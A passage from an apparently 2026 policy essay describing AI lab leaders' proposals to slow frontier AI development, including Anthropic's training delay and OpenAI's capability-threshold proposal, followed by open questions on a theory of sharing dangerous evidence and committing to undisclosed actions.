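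The heads of the companies followed in September. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), sorted by how many others each one needs. Anthropic would take the first on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators. The second, limiting the rate of progress, would need the whole industry and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, the support of governments. The third would need other countries, including authoritarian ones. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

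A company can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up. On 30 November Anthropic announced something that might require a sacrifice, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes both the law Amodei wants and what the company is already doing.

| Measure | What Anthropic is doing alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before a new model helps to build its successor | 14 days, as a trial | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
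| Holding back training | Main training of its next model moved from November to January, or later if security isn't ready | Power to block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Already at work | Employee-like access at every frontier company |

The figures come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He considers self-regulation insufficient because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. In terms of the table that opens this section, he doubts he can be 60% sure of everyone else.

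A six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, since a company that didn't believe in pacing would want to avoid losing the time. It is hard to say how much the company loses. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and their price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Investors evidently didn't think the announcement as a whole would hurt the company.

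A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text, and published its own figures although competitors could use them. OpenAI also said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would protect careful companies from this.

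A shared measure would let every company see where the others stand, which is most of what C's director wants to know about A and B, but it wouldn't show where the danger begins. Amodei's essay doesn't give values for its thresholds either, and would leave an agency to set them. If Barrett and Dannenberg's results carry over, companies that fear a danger but don't know at what level it begins will each go a little further, even if their leaders sincerely endorse restraint. A legal limit avoids this problem by setting a definite threshold while the danger remains uncertain, since a company that crosses it faces a regulator whether or not a catastrophe follows.

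Critics think the companies are negotiating within too small a group. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement without China can't be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, but Lifland objects that Amodei says little about this in the second essay and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

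Amodei also hopes good practice will spread without agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but answers that it works well only if a company stays near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer. Recruitment also can't spread a precaution whose purpose is secret, because candidates have to know about a practice and admire it.

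By early December each company had said what it would do or support, but neither Anthropic's delay nor OpenAI's proposal obliged any other company to do anything.

### Questions for a missing theory

Economists have good models of people who can't prove what they know, and of people who can prove it and choose whether to. The researcher can prove what she knows, but the proof itself is a weapon. A theory of dangerous evidence would have to identify which message makes Nonlinear's B − H (better preparation minus help to bad actors) largest when the recipients know that she chose it for that reason and will draw conclusions from what she left out. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled a speaker with two audiences in 1989, but in their model a message only changes what people believe. The theory would also have to count what the message enables people to do. It should show, for instance,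 when a warner does better to tell three directors a little each than to tell one examiner everything.

The next gap is in how to combine advice from several people who have seen the reasons. If five of them send a director alarming estimates, how little could they reveal about the overlap in their sources and still let him get within, say, five percentage points of what the full evidence supports? Cryptographic methods already let two people find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. These methods would detect when two analysts cite the same informant by the same code, but not when two informants heard the story from the same third person. The theory would therefore have to cover where evidence came from as well as who holds it.

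Finally, people would need a way to commit to an action without learning its purpose. Suppose the three laboratories agree to carry out any instruction on a list whenever an examiner sends it. A long list hides the reason well, because an adversary who sees one project close has many possible explanations, but it also requires each director to give up more control. Which lists would a sceptical director accept, given how often he expects the examiner to be wrong? Could the examiner hide a real instruction among harmless drills, and how many drills would the laboratories tolerate? A court would also have to decide how to treat a director who broke the agreement and asked, in his defence, to see the reasons.
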